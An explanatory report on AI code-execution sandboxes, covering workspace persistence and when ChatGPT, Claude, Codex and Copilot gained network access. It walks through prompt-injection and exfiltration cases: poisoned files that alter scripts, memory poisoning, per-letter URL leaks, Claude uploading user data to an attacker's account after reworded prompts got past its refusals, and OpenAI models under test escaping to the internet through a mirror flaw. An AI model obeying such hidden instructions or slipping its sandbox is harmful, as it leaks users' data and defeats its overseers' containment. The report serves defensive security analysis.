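The fixes closed the routes that researchers had reported, but the public evidence for them is uneven. For AgentCore, the evidence is BeyondTrust's statement that the DNS route no longer works and the blog's separate test. For ChatGPT, Check Point does not describe what OpenAI changed. *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, reports that the sandbox could not look up outside addresses. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an error message inside the sandbox does not prove that no data left it. For Copilot,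 Lahav does not say that Microsoft removed the host's internet access. If the host is still connected, another flaw like the first could open the same route.

No one has publicly identified a victim of these three flaws. The Hacker News (2026) says there is no evidence of malicious use of the ChatGPT flaw, but does not say who checked. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the AgentCore case as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. STAR Labs' *Microsoft Azure Kubernetes Service* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record for the host flaw, which marks it "Not Exploited".

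This is limited reassurance because leaks are hard to notice, as Lampson pointed out, and the providers own the logs that might reveal one. The researchers do not mention any search of past logs for signs of abuse.

No one can calculate from these cases how often closed sandboxes fail. The researchers mostly work for companies that sell security products and have an interest in publishing dramatic results, and tests that find nothing are rarely published. Providers can also fix a flaw without announcing it. OpenAI says it found the DNS problem itself, but the public learned of it from Check Point.

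## Does it matter whether the workspace is erased?

How much a leak exposes depends partly on what the sandbox holds at the time. If the provider erases the workspace after each session, an attacker can find only the current session's files there. If files are kept between sessions, an attacker may find months of work, and one who gets in once can plant a file for a later session to use. Erasing the workspace doesn't affect the information that chat products also store outside the sandbox.

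### Four things that can outlast a session

Suppose the shop manager asks for a sales chart. The model loads the table into Python as "sales", saves a corrected copy to disk and starts a small web server inside the sandbox to preview the chart. The loaded table is an interpreter variable, which exists only in the Python program's memory. The corrected copy is a file, and the server is a running process. The provider stores the conversation outside the sandbox, including the manager's questions, the model's code and any totals the code printed.

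These can end at different times. If the web server stops, the variable and the file remain. If Python restarts, the variable disappears, but the model can load the file again. In the sandbox that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offers developers, variables last until the developer deletes them or the current container ends. Deleting the sandbox removes the process, the variable and the file, but the totals remain in the chat.

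A hidden instruction can also remain after the workspace is erased. If the model printed the row of the sales table that contained it, the instruction is now part of the conversation, and the model may read it again with every later message, even in a new container. Starting a new chat removes it, unless the product carries something over from the old one.

Many products carry something over between sessions. ChatGPT's Library keeps uploaded and generated files after a session ends, with storage from 500 MB on free accounts to 100 GB on the Pro plan, according to *Tin vui cho tất cả người dùng ChatGPT*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14. Users can also add their own storage. kevins981's *Files Are All You Need* describes connecting ChatGPT to Google Drive so that it can keep notes in Google Docs and read them in later sessions. Even if the provider erases every sandbox, the model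 then has persistent files to work from.

After Anthropic's February 2026 exercise with a malicious prompt, staff posted the prompt in Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's own AI agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. Erasing the agents' sandboxes would have left the prompt in Slack, where another agent could have read it.

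### How long providers keep a sandbox

| Sandbox | Files | Interpreter variables | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickHouse code interpreter | Erased after each run | Erased after each run | None |
| ChatGPT code interpreter, 2023 | Kept for the length of the chat, up to a time limit | The same | None |
| OpenAI containers for developers | Kept until 20 minutes pass without use | Not specified | None by default; optional allowlist |
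| Anthropic containers, October 2025 | Kept for up to 30 days from creation, if the developer reuses the container | Not mentioned | None |
| Anthropic containers, current terms | New container for each request unless reused; saved after about 5 idle minutes; restorable until 30 days after creation | Can return with a reused container | None |
| ChatGPT Work, August 2026 | Kept across sessions, with no stated limit | Not specified | Open by default |

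The strictest design in the table comes from the database company ClickHouse, which gives each run its own sandbox. Variables and files do not carry over to the next run unless the model loads them again. Output files still appear in the conversation for the user to download, so the user can bring an altered file back.

OpenAI's 20-minute limit restarts with each use, so a program that used the container every 15 minutes would never let it expire under that rule. Anthropic's 30-day limit runs from the container's creation, and use does not extend it.

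OpenAI recommends that developers treat its containers as temporary and store all related data on their own systems. Its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, automates this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), the toolkit stores a task's state outside the sandbox. If a container fails, the toolkit restores the saved state in a new one and continues from the last checkpoint.

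A new container is therefore not always clean. If an attacker planted a file before the checkpoint, restoring the checkpoint brings the file back. To remove it, the developer would have to find out when the file arrived and restore a checkpoint from before then.

### How Anthropic's terms changed

Anthropic's October 2025 documentation already included the 30-day limit. A developer could send the identifier of an earlier container with a new request and find the files still there. The page did not mention interpreter variables or explain what happened to an idle container.

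According to the current documentation, Anthropic saves the container's state after about five minutes without activity, and a later request with the same identifier restores it. Since the tool version dated January 2026, Python's variables can also survive from one request to the next if the developer has turned on the feature that lets code call other tools. The manager's model could then continue with the loaded table the following week without reading the file again. The older page did not cover idle containers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic changed how it handles them or only began to document it.

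Developers can easily misread these terms because each response gives a shorter expiry time, which moves forward with use, instead of the 30-day limit. They can also lose files by accident. Anthropic sometimes pauses a long reply and lets the developer continue it with another request. If that request leaves out the container's identifier, it runs in a new container without the files from the first part of the reply.

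Reusing the wrong container can expose one customer's files to another. Anthropic restricts a container to one section of a developer's account, but a developer may serve many customers from the same section. If the developer's software sent one customer's container identifier with another customer's request, the second customer's code would have access to the first customer's files. This is less likely because Anthropic creates a new container for each request unless the developer asks to reuse one.

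### ChatGPT Work's shared files

In July 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out longer office tasks on a cloud computer. Willison tested how it stores files in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026). Each session gets its own folder, but the folders remain after the session ends, and he had accumulated 171 of them. As far as he could tell, all running sessions share the same storage, so a change made in one appears immediately in the others. The sessions do not seem to share running processes, and one session could not reach a web server running in another. Ordinary ChatGPT chats still start with an empty file area that no other chat can access.

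In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, an essay based on tests from outside OpenAI, Shlok (2026) concludes that the company copies the workspace to permanent storage and restores it on new virtual machines as needed, so the files do not depend on a particular machine.

Shlok also found that the agent looks through other tasks' folders only when the user tells it to, and can then change the files it finds. By default, it learns about earlier tasks from a short summary, and it can search past conversations through a separate tool. OpenAI keeps the conversations, the Library and the user's memory profile outside the cloud computer, and the agent cannot edit the profile.

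Willison's and Shlok's findings are consistent if every task can access all the folders in storage but the model normally stays in its own task's folder. The separation between one user's tasks would then depend on the model following instructions, and a prompt injection could overcome it by telling the model to open the other folders. The memory profile is better protected because the agent cannot write to it directly.

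Keeping several copies also makes a bad file harder to remove. When a user uploads a file, ChatGPT Work puts one copy in the Library and another in the task's folder, and does not sync them. If the manager corrected a poisoned price list in the Library, the original task would still read the old copy when it resumed.

### A poisoned price list

Suppose the manager uses a cleaning script every Monday to prepare the week's sales table. One Monday, the manager also uploads a supplier's price list. It contains a hidden instruction to change the script so that it drops every tenth sale of a rival supplier's umbrellas, and the model follows it. The shop sold 500 of the rival's umbrellas, but the report shows 450.

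If the workspace is ephemeral, the provider erases the altered script when the session ends. The next Monday, the manager starts a new chat and uploads only the sales table. The model writes a new script that counts all the sales, so the attack has spoiled just one report. It would continue only if the manager had saved the altered script and uploaded it again, or if a memory feature had stored the instruction.

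If the workspace persists, the manager asks the model to use last week's script, and the rival's sales again come out a tenth too low, even though the price list is no longer involved. A filter that checked the new sales table and conversation for hidden instructions would find none, because the harm now comes from ordinary-looking code in the manager's own folder. The harm could continue for months, even without internet access.

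A planted file can also take effect before anyone asks for it, because some programs read settings files when they start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command that Claude Code ran at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

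Anthropic calls the wider risk "persistent memory poisoning". If a malicious instruction gets into a memory feature, an instruction file, a shared folder or the saved state of a scheduled agent, the agent loads it each time it starts. The company expects products will need to screen this material more often at the start of a session. It calls the threat a growing one but does not describe an actual attack, so there is little evidence yet of how often these attacks happen or how well screening works.

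### Accumulated data and unobserved work

Erasure also stops private data from building up. A workspace that keeps a year of weekly tables holds 52 times as many as the manager needs for one report. The extra tables increase the harm from a theft, even if they don't make one more likely, and from an accident, such as a script that overwrites every table it can find.

Erasing the workspace also makes it harder for a model to continue a project that nobody asked for. Without saved files, the model would have to pass along its partial results through its answers, an output file or a memory feature, and users can inspect much of that. In a persistent workspace like ChatGPT Work's, it could leave them in one of 171 folders. Shlok notes that these folders have opaque names and that nothing readable links them to their conversations, so a user would have trouble telling which task had created a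 file.

Scheduled tasks add to this concern because they start without the user. ChatGPT Work can run a saved prompt at a set time, such as a weekly job search or a daily scan of the user's email. In *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, OpenAI lists automatic review, separate identities for agents and activity monitoring as protections it uses in addition to sandboxing for long-lived agents inside the company.

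### The case for keeping files

Some work takes longer than a session. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), which announced a cloud service for running agents, argues that useful agents need to run reliably for days in environments where they can save intermediate results. An agent that converts thousands of old invoices into a table should not have to start again because a container failed on the second day.

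Persistence is also more convenient for shorter tasks. In Shlok's example, the agent creates a folder with the source material, analysis and slides for a client's presentation, and returns to it when the user asks for changes. If the workspace were erased, the user would have to upload everything again, and the model might redo the analysis slightly differently. Anthropic acknowledges that erasing the workspace on claude.ai keeps the possible damage small but also limits what Claude can do there.

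Files that remain can also serve as evidence. When an OpenAI container expires, the developer can still see a snapshot of its basic details, but the container's data is gone. The conversation may preserve the code that the model wrote. But in Check Point's attack on ChatGPT, the commands sent through DNS never appeared in the chat, so an investigator would have needed traces from the sandbox or the network.

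Saved files are reliable evidence only if the sandboxed code cannot change them. A provider can keep them outside the sandbox or restrict the code's access to them. Claude Cowork, for example, can open a folder as read-only, with full access, or with permission to change files but not delete them. The attack in the price list could not have altered the manager's cleaning script if the script had been opened as read-only.

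### Persistence and network access

Providers can choose persistence and network access independently. In OpenAI's developer reference, a container's expiry time and its network policy are separate settings. Anthropic's containers last up to 30 days and have no internet access, but a provider could also give full internet access to a sandbox that it erases after a minute.

Persistence and internet access each make the other riskier. Suppose a poisoned file arrives in the tenth week of the manager's year with instructions for the model to send out customer data. If the sandbox has open internet access but an ephemeral workspace, the attacker can take that week's table but needs another poisoned file to take the next. If the workspace is persistent but the sandbox is closed, the code cannot send out any tables, though it can keep distorting the reports. With both persistence and open access,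 the code can send the ten tables already stored and, if the manager keeps using the altered script, the 42 that follow.

Stored logins can increase the risk further. ChatGPT Work controls a browser on a separate machine, and Shlok found that after signing into Google in one task, a new task was also signed in. The agent does not see the stored passwords, and the product keeps a record of the sites where the agent may act. But a hidden instruction in the second task could still direct the agent to misuse an account the user had signed into for the first.

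Sharing files between sessions can also undo network isolation. Code in a session without internet access could save the customers' names in a shared folder, and code in a later, connected session could send them out, without either session breaking its own network rules. A provider that offers both kinds of session can prevent this by giving the connected one a new workspace and copying in only the files it needs.

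## When did providers open their sandboxes to the network?

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered sandboxes both with and without internet access. They had added access one product at a time, mostly between June 2025 and July 2026. Coding agents came first, followed by Anthropic's Claude app and then ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's original code interpreter also gained limited access, which seems to have disappeared later.

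The companies announced some of these changes. Users discovered others by testing the products, and those changes may have come months before anyone noticed them.

| Date | Product | What changed | Default | Who could change it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT code interpreter | Launched without internet access | Closed | Only OpenAI | Announced |
| 3 June 2025 | Codex in the cloud | Optional internet access while the model works | Off | The user, for each environment | Announced |
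| July 2025 | GitHub Copilot coding agent | New controls over existing access | Selected sites | Whoever manages the project's settings | Announced |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | A browser that can operate websites | Not specified | Not specified | Outside account |
| 9 September 2025 | File creation in the Claude app | Code can install packages and reach GitHub | Off until the user switched the feature on | The user | Announced |
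| Between September 2025 and January 2026 | Ordinary ChatGPT chats | Package installation and file downloads | On, including free accounts | No setting reported | User tests |
| By May 2026 | File creation in the Claude app | Available on every plan | Depends on the plan | Users, or owners of Team and Enterprise accounts | Help page |
| Between January and August 2026 | Ordinary ChatGPT chats | Package installation stopped working | Closed | No setting reported | User tests |
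| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | General internet access for code | Apparently open | Allowlist available; administrators can turn Work off | Launch announced; network default from user tests |

### The closed years

For more than two years, users who tested ChatGPT's interpreter found that it had no internet access. In July 2024, Willison wrote that it could not make outbound requests. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, a user's account that was online by December 2024, reports that DNS lookups failed and that code in the sandbox could not reach public sites even by IP address. In September 2025, *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter* (Willison, 2025) still described ChatGPT's version as having no internet access.

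The failed lookups are puzzling because Check Point later used DNS to get data out of the same product. OpenAI may have enabled lookups after 2024, or the lookups may already have been leaving the sandbox while the code saw only an error message, as in BeyondTrust's test of Amazon's interpreter.

### Coding agents in mid-2025

OpenAI launched the hosted version of Codex, which works on a developer's project in OpenAI's cloud, in May 2025 with no internet access while the model was working. On 3 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that users could turn access on. He wrote that it was "off by default" and told people to read about the risks carefully. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, called the approach sensible.

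On the same day, OpenAI began offering Codex to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan. Until then, only Pro subscribers had it, so Plus subscribers never used the version that could not access the internet.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, in a copy from May 2026, still describes internet access as off by default. A user can enable it for a particular environment, the saved configuration for a project's sandbox, and allow a preset list of sites, a custom list or the whole internet. A Chinese edition from September 2026, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, gives the same default. Willison counted 71 domains on the preset list in June 2025, and it still had 71 in September 2026, although OpenAI had said it would keep the list up to date.

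According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), members of an Enterprise workspace have been able to share Codex environments with colleagues since 29 September 2026. Network access is set for each environment, so whoever configures a shared one presumably also decides what their colleagues' code can reach. OpenAI recommends that customers with regulated workspaces limit Codex to internal sources or a list of trusted sites.

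GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which writes changes to software projects, could already reach selected sites from its sandbox before July 2025. That month, GitHub added a settings page to each project, which it presented as an easier way to control access. Developers could use the page to add sites, turn off the firewall completely, or remove GitHub's recommended list of sites, which made the sandbox more restrictive than before. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the changes it submits for review.

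OpenAI also released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to Shlok, this product and its predecessor, Operator, let ChatGPT click through websites and complete forms. OpenAI had deliberately left such actions out of its 2023 browser. This major expansion of what the model could do came through the browser, and Shlok does not describe what network access the agent's code had.

### Claude opens its app but not its developer tool

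Anthropic's file creation feature launched in the Claude app on 9 September 2025, and the code it ran could use the network from the first day. It was a preview for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, with Pro to follow. This was the first time that ordinary Claude users could run code on Anthropic's servers. The announcement warned that internet access "may put your data at risk".

Willison turned on the feature in his settings and tested its limits. Claude's code could install a Python package but could not load a page from one of his own websites, because a proxy allowed connections only to Anthropic's own services, GitHub, and the main collections of Python and JavaScript packages. At the time, Claude's sandbox allowed more network access than ChatGPT's.

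Anthropic's code execution tool for developers had no internet access throughout this period. If a shop manager asks Claude for an unusual kind of chart in the app, the model can install the software to draw it, but in a sales assistant that a developer builds on Anthropic's tool, the same model has to rely on the preinstalled libraries.

By May 2026, the Claude app's feature was no longer a preview. Anthropic had turned it on by default for all individual plans, including the free one. Its November 2026 help page gives these defaults:

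| Plan | Running code | Network access | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | On | On, for approved sources | The user |
| Team | On | Off according to one passage; on for package installation according to another | The organisation's owners |
| Enterprise | On for new organisations | Off | The organisation's owners |

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's help page already contradicted itself about the Team plan, and Anthropic had not corrected this six months later. The setup instructions are more specific. They name the setting and describe it as on by default, with access to package managers only. A third passage, which covers both Team and Enterprise, also labels that level the default. This could just mean the level an owner gets after turning on network access, but that reading does not explain the setup instructions. Anthropic may have changed the default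 and updated only part of the page.

The approved list has also grown, from 11 addresses in Willison's September 2025 copy to 16 in the November 2026 version. The newer version adds addresses for the programming language Rust and the Linux distribution Ubuntu. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can add other sites, or allow every site except those that Anthropic blocks for legal reasons.

Anthropic also added a restriction between May and November 2026. Once Claude has used a person's linked accounts in its Personal Finance feature, it may be unable to run code in that chat. It can still make plain text files, such as a table, but may be unable to produce a spreadsheet or PDF. Anthropic does not explain the rule. One effect is to keep financial records out of a sandbox that has some network access by default on individual plans.

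### An opening that OpenAI did not announce

In January 2026, Willison asked ChatGPT for twenty years of air quality data for Los Angeles. ChatGPT found a spreadsheet on the web and saved it in the sandbox, which he had not known it could do. He tested the interpreter further and reported in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that it could now install Python and JavaScript packages and run code in ten more programming languages. The new features also worked in a free account, so they were probably not a limited preview.

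Willison found no documentation of the change and guessed that it had happened in the previous few months. In a September 2025 review, he had noted that Claude's sandbox, unlike ChatGPT's, could install packages, so OpenAI probably added this ability between then and 26 January 2026.

Ordinary connections from the sandbox still failed after the change. Packages came through OpenAI's internal proxy, and a separate tool fetched files from the web. When Willison had the model examine its environment, it found a network setting with the value "caas_packages_only". This suggests that OpenAI had chosen to allow only package installation, though it had not told users.

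By 30 August 2026, package installation no longer seemed to work. When Willison asked ordinary ChatGPT to install packages or contact websites, the sandbox's proxy blocked the attempts. He again found no explanation and wished OpenAI kept better records of its changes. He did not say whether the separate file-download tool had also stopped working.

OpenAI's release notes for Enterprise and Edu customers from October 2025 to 26 October 2026 do not mention package installation being added or removed, though they include changes as minor as ChatGPT turning long pasted text into an attachment. OpenAI's help page on data analysis does not help date the change either, because its June 2026 warning about external web requests would have been accurate with or without package installation.

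The evidence that ChatGPT's sandbox was closed again is weaker than the evidence that it was opened. In January, Willison published a detailed account of successful installations, which are hard to explain unless the route existed. A failed installation could result from a temporary fault, a setting on one account or a feature that OpenAI was testing on some users, and Willison later wrote only that installation did not "seem" to work. Ordinary ChatGPT was probably closed again by late August, apart perhaps from the download tool, and OpenAI had apparently not announced any change by the end of October.

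### ChatGPT Work and its defaults

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. In Willison's August tests, code running in it could copy projects from GitHub, install the software they needed and use that software to contact other sites. Users can restrict the code to an allowlist, but the default appeared to allow access to the whole internet. This was a much larger change than allowing package installation. OpenAI still offers the closed interpreter in another tab of the same app.

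OpenAI documented the launch, but its release notes do not mention that Work's code can reach the internet. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a September 2026 guide for the Californian university's staff and students, does describe code execution with internet access. It is weak independent confirmation, because the university created the page three days after Willison published his findings and the page lists many of the same features.

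Work is available only on paid plans, and not on Go, the cheapest. Enterprise and Edu customers had a two-week preview in which Work was off unless an administrator enabled it. On 23 July, OpenAI changed the default to on unless an administrator had opted out. An organisation that did nothing therefore gained a sandbox with internet access, even if its members had previously had only one without it.

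Members of Chico State have to request access to Work, although the university can usually approve requests automatically, and they must not use it with data that the university classifies as Level 1 or Level 2. The university also restricts canvas, a ChatGPT interface for editing text and code. OpenAI's *Feature controls and integrations with your tools* explains that Enterprise administrators can decide whether code runs in canvas and what network access it has by default. Chico State's *Overview of ChatGPT Edu Workspace Settings* lists code execution in canvas as enabled and its network access as disabled.

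Administrators can also misjudge who has access. Since 13 August 2026, OpenAI has combined the permissions of all the roles a person holds in an Enterprise or Edu workspace. If one role grants an eligible permission, the person has it, even if it is "Off" in another role. Suppose a company turns Work off for its finance role and leaves it on for project leads. An accountant who also leads a project could still use Work unless the administrator turned it off in both roles.

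Inside Work, the defaults vary by feature. Code appears to have open network access, but the browser normally asks before visiting a new site, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Users can let ChatGPT approve sites that look safe, or allow all sites, which OpenAI advises against. In Enterprise workspaces, public website publishing and tasks triggered by incoming messages in apps such as Gmail are off by default.

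If Willison is right about the code, the browser's permission prompt protects less than it seems to. The manager could refuse to let the browser open an unfamiliar site while a program in the same task contacted that site without a prompt. The browser and code settings would match only if someone had also given the code an allowlist.

### Access that providers took away or narrowed

Some providers have made their sandboxes more restrictive. OpenAI and Amazon closed the DNS routes in ChatGPT and AgentCore in early 2026. Both products were already supposed to be isolated, so the fixes brought them closer to their original descriptions. OpenAI also introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outside connections. It can restrict a feature that uses the network even when a person's role permits that feature.

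CassidyAI, a small company that provides AI agents to organisations, originally gave its sandboxes access to all domains. New customers' sandboxes can now reach only package managers and any sites the customer adds by default, but older customers keep full access until an administrator changes the setting, and the change applies only to new sessions. Keeping the old access avoids breaking existing work, but it may leave the customers who have used the product longest with the least protection.

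Google is difficult to place in this chronology because neither its loosely worded documentation nor Carta and Gardner's 2024 test of Gemini gives a date for opening the code execution tool to the internet.

OpenAI's next change could affect far more people than any of these. Shlok reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed that ordinary Chat and Work will merge by the end of 2026. Work and Codex together had reportedly reached 10 million users three weeks after Work's launch, while ChatGPT as a whole had about a billion a week. If the combined product keeps Work's network default, most of those people will move from a closed sandbox to an open one without choosing to. OpenAI could instead keep the code offline until a user turns on access, as it does with Codex. The two modes were still separate on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in Work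 and Codex but not in Chat.

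## What does each kind of partial network access give up?

A provider can give a sandbox partial network access by letting in software from a mirror or files from the web, or by permitting traffic to a short list of sites. Any of these could save the shop manager from finding exchange rates or a missing library by hand, but each gives up part of a closed sandbox's guarantee against downloads, outside contact and leaks.

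### Package mirrors

A package mirror lets code install public software from a server that the provider runs. ChatGPT's sandbox could use one in January 2026. Willison found settings there that directed pip and npm, the standard installers for Python and JavaScript, to a server inside OpenAI's network instead of the public collections. The installers logged in as "reader", which suggests that they could download packages but not publish them. Other settings pointed to mirrors for Go, Java and Rust, although the sandbox did not have Rust installed.

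With a mirror, the provider no longer has to predict which libraries users will need, but it loses control over which programs enter the sandbox. Strangers write the packages in the public collections, and a mirror that copies everything will include the malicious ones. An installed package can usually read and change the same files as the model's code, so a malicious one could alter the sales totals or collect the customers' names.

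It would still have trouble sending the customer names anywhere. If the mirror doesn't hold a package, it may request the package from the public collection, which sends the package's name outside the provider's network. But that request goes to whoever runs the collection, not to a server the attacker chose, so it is a poor way to steal a customer list.

Like a proxy, the mirror is a target because it has an internet connection and accepts requests from untrusted code. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models under test in July 2026 reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a package mirror made by JFrog. Willison found the name Artifactory in the settings of ChatGPT's sandbox, so OpenAI probably used the same product there, but this does not show that the same flaw exposed ChatGPT's users.

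### Files that the tool layer fetches

A mirror cannot supply exchange rates or other data from ordinary websites. The tool layer can fetch a file containing such data and put it in the sandbox, as ChatGPT did with Willison's air quality spreadsheet. The model provides a web address and a place to save the file, and software outside the sandbox makes the request.

This kind of access gives up two parts of the guarantee. Files that the user did not choose, and that may contain hidden instructions, can enter the sandbox, and data can leave in the address of each request.

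ChatGPT's download tool limited that risk by accepting only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. When Willison asked the model to build an address containing extra data and download from it, the tool returned an error because the model had not viewed that address before. A separate browsing tool opened an address with a short made-up addition, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained his earlier prompts. Willison thought the design was safe, but wondered whether it would withstand a determined security researcher.

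The strength of such a rule depends on what counts as having appeared. In September 2025, Anthropic's web-fetching tool for developers accepted any address in a user's message. Willison points out in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that developers often paste text from strangers into those messages, such as an email for the model to summarise. The tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched, and Ayush Paul used this gap. His site had a separate link for each letter, so Claude never had to invent an address (Willison, 2026).

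OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule for ChatGPT. A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may automatically open an address the crawler has already recorded, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

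According to OpenAI, a check called Safe Url looks for requests that would send a third party something the model learned in the conversation. When it finds one, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. Showing the information is more useful than a general warning about an unfamiliar site, because the user can see, for example, that the address contains a customer's name.

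A model limited to a list of known addresses can still leak small amounts of data through its choice of which ones to visit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by Johann Rehberger, notes that an ordinary blog may already have 36 indexed pages, enough for one per letter and digit. An attacker who controls the blog could assign a character to each page and read the order of visits in the server's logs. A password of 16 lowercase letters and digits would take 16 requests, or eight if the blog had 1,296 pages, one for each pair of characters.

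Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session, or use a stored copy the second time, to stop an attacker from reusing a page for a repeated letter. He calls OpenAI's rule a significant improvement but not a complete solution. The rule also has to cover every part of the product that can open an address. OpenAI's earlier protection, from December 2023, was at first missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

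Reading stored pages, as Lockdown Mode does, also avoids the problem. Web search in Codex uses stored results by default, from an index that OpenAI maintains. A stored page can still contain hidden instructions, and it may be too old to give that day's exchange rates.

### A connection that closes before the model starts

During setup, hosted Codex lets the developer install whatever a project needs from any site, without relying on a mirror, but it goes offline by default once setup ends.

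Closing the connection after the setup program runs and before the model starts protects against prompt injection. If a bug report contains a hidden instruction, the model reads it only after the connection has closed, so the code it writes cannot send anything over the network. This is less flexible than a mirror, because if the model finds halfway through that it needs another library, the developer has to add it to the setup program and start again.

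The guarantee does not apply during setup. Packages can run their own code while they install, so a malicious one could send out the project's files and any secrets the setup program uses. It could also leave altered software behind for the model to use offline. Closing the connection later does not undo either kind of damage.

Private data is therefore safest if it enters the sandbox after the connection closes. The manager's setup program could download the day's rates first, and the tool layer could add the sales table once the sandbox was offline. A software project is harder to protect this way, because the setup program usually needs the project's files to work out what to install.

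### Allowlists

An allowlist lets the model connect to the internet while it works, but only to named sites. If the manager allowed a central bank's website, the model could fetch new rates whenever it needed them.

The rules for matching domain names also need care. In the version of Codex that runs on a user's machine, an entry for "example.com" covers only that exact name, while "\*.example.com" covers names such as "api.example.com" but not "example.com" itself. A rule that denies a site overrides one that allows it.

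The larger difficulty is deciding which sites are safe to list. In November 2025, the default allowlist for the browser tool in Antigravity, Google's coding application, included webhook.site, where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. An attacker could send data there and read it later. A site can also become unsafe after someone lists it. Salesforce's AI assistant was allowed to load images from a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered the domain and received customers' details in their server's records.

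A permitted site may also redirect visitors to another site. OpenAI gives this as a reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites, since a check of only the first address would miss the final destination. A sandbox can avoid this problem by sending every new connection, including any that follows a redirect, through the same proxy.

### Anthropic's own file service

The best-documented allowlist failure involved Anthropic's own domain. When users turned on network access for code in the Claude app, the default setting was "Package managers only", which Anthropic said balanced functionality with security. The short list of approved domains began with api.anthropic.com, which developers' software uses to reach Anthropic's models and other services.

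One of those services stores files. Rehberger's *Claude Pirate* (Embrace The Red, October 2025) showed that hidden instructions in a document could get Claude to upload a user's data to it with the attacker's access key, which put the data in the attacker's account. The demonstration took the user's most recent conversation, which Claude could retrieve through its memory feature. Each file could be up to 30 MB, and an attacker could upload several.

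Claude's own caution was the only protection, because the proxy would have allowed the upload every time. The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because a key in the document looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually found wording that got past the refusals.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, treating it as a model safety issue. On 30 October, Anthropic told Rehberger that such flaws were in scope and blamed a process error. Rehberger was right to object to the first answer, because the network setting determined whether tricking the model could expose the user's data. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* also covered the report.

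Anthropic had still not closed the route when it launched Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same attack on Cowork. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and uploaded a file with hidden instructions. Cowork then sent the attacker's account a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers, without asking the user to approve anything.

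PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security risks, ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records, even though PromptArmor considered it more resistant to hidden instructions and The Decoder noted that it was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Using a stronger model may have made the attack harder, but it did not prevent it.

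Anthropic had warned users to watch for suspicious actions and keep sensitive files away from Cowork. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise such actions. Anthropic had also promoted Cowork as a way to organise the files on a user's desktop, which is hard to do without giving it access to private ones. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine in response.

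Anthropic later confirmed this flaw in its own account of how it contains Claude. It described the attack on Cowork and concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The proxy had checked the destination, found it on the allowlist and let the request through, as Anthropic had designed it to.

Anthropic's fix checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. Cowork's virtual machine receives a temporary credential for each session, and a new proxy passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that credential, so it rejects the attacker's key. If Claude is tricked into uploading a file now, the file goes to the user's own account, where the attacker cannot read it. The proxy also blocks requests that would have Anthropic's servers fetch something from an outside address, since these could also have been used to send data out. Rehberger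 had proposed much the same solution in October, suggesting that the sandbox be allowed to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Web traffic is normally encrypted. A proxy can check a site's name without decrypting the request, but to check the credential, it has to decrypt the request, inspect it and encrypt it again. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request by the time it reaches Anthropic's servers. However, code that took control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

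Anthropic describes this fix only for Cowork. Rehberger found the flaw in the Claude app, which runs the code on Anthropic's servers, and the company does not explain how or when it fixed it there.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain allows every function that code can reach there. Cowork needed the domain to contact the model, but the domain also accepted file uploads to any customer's account.

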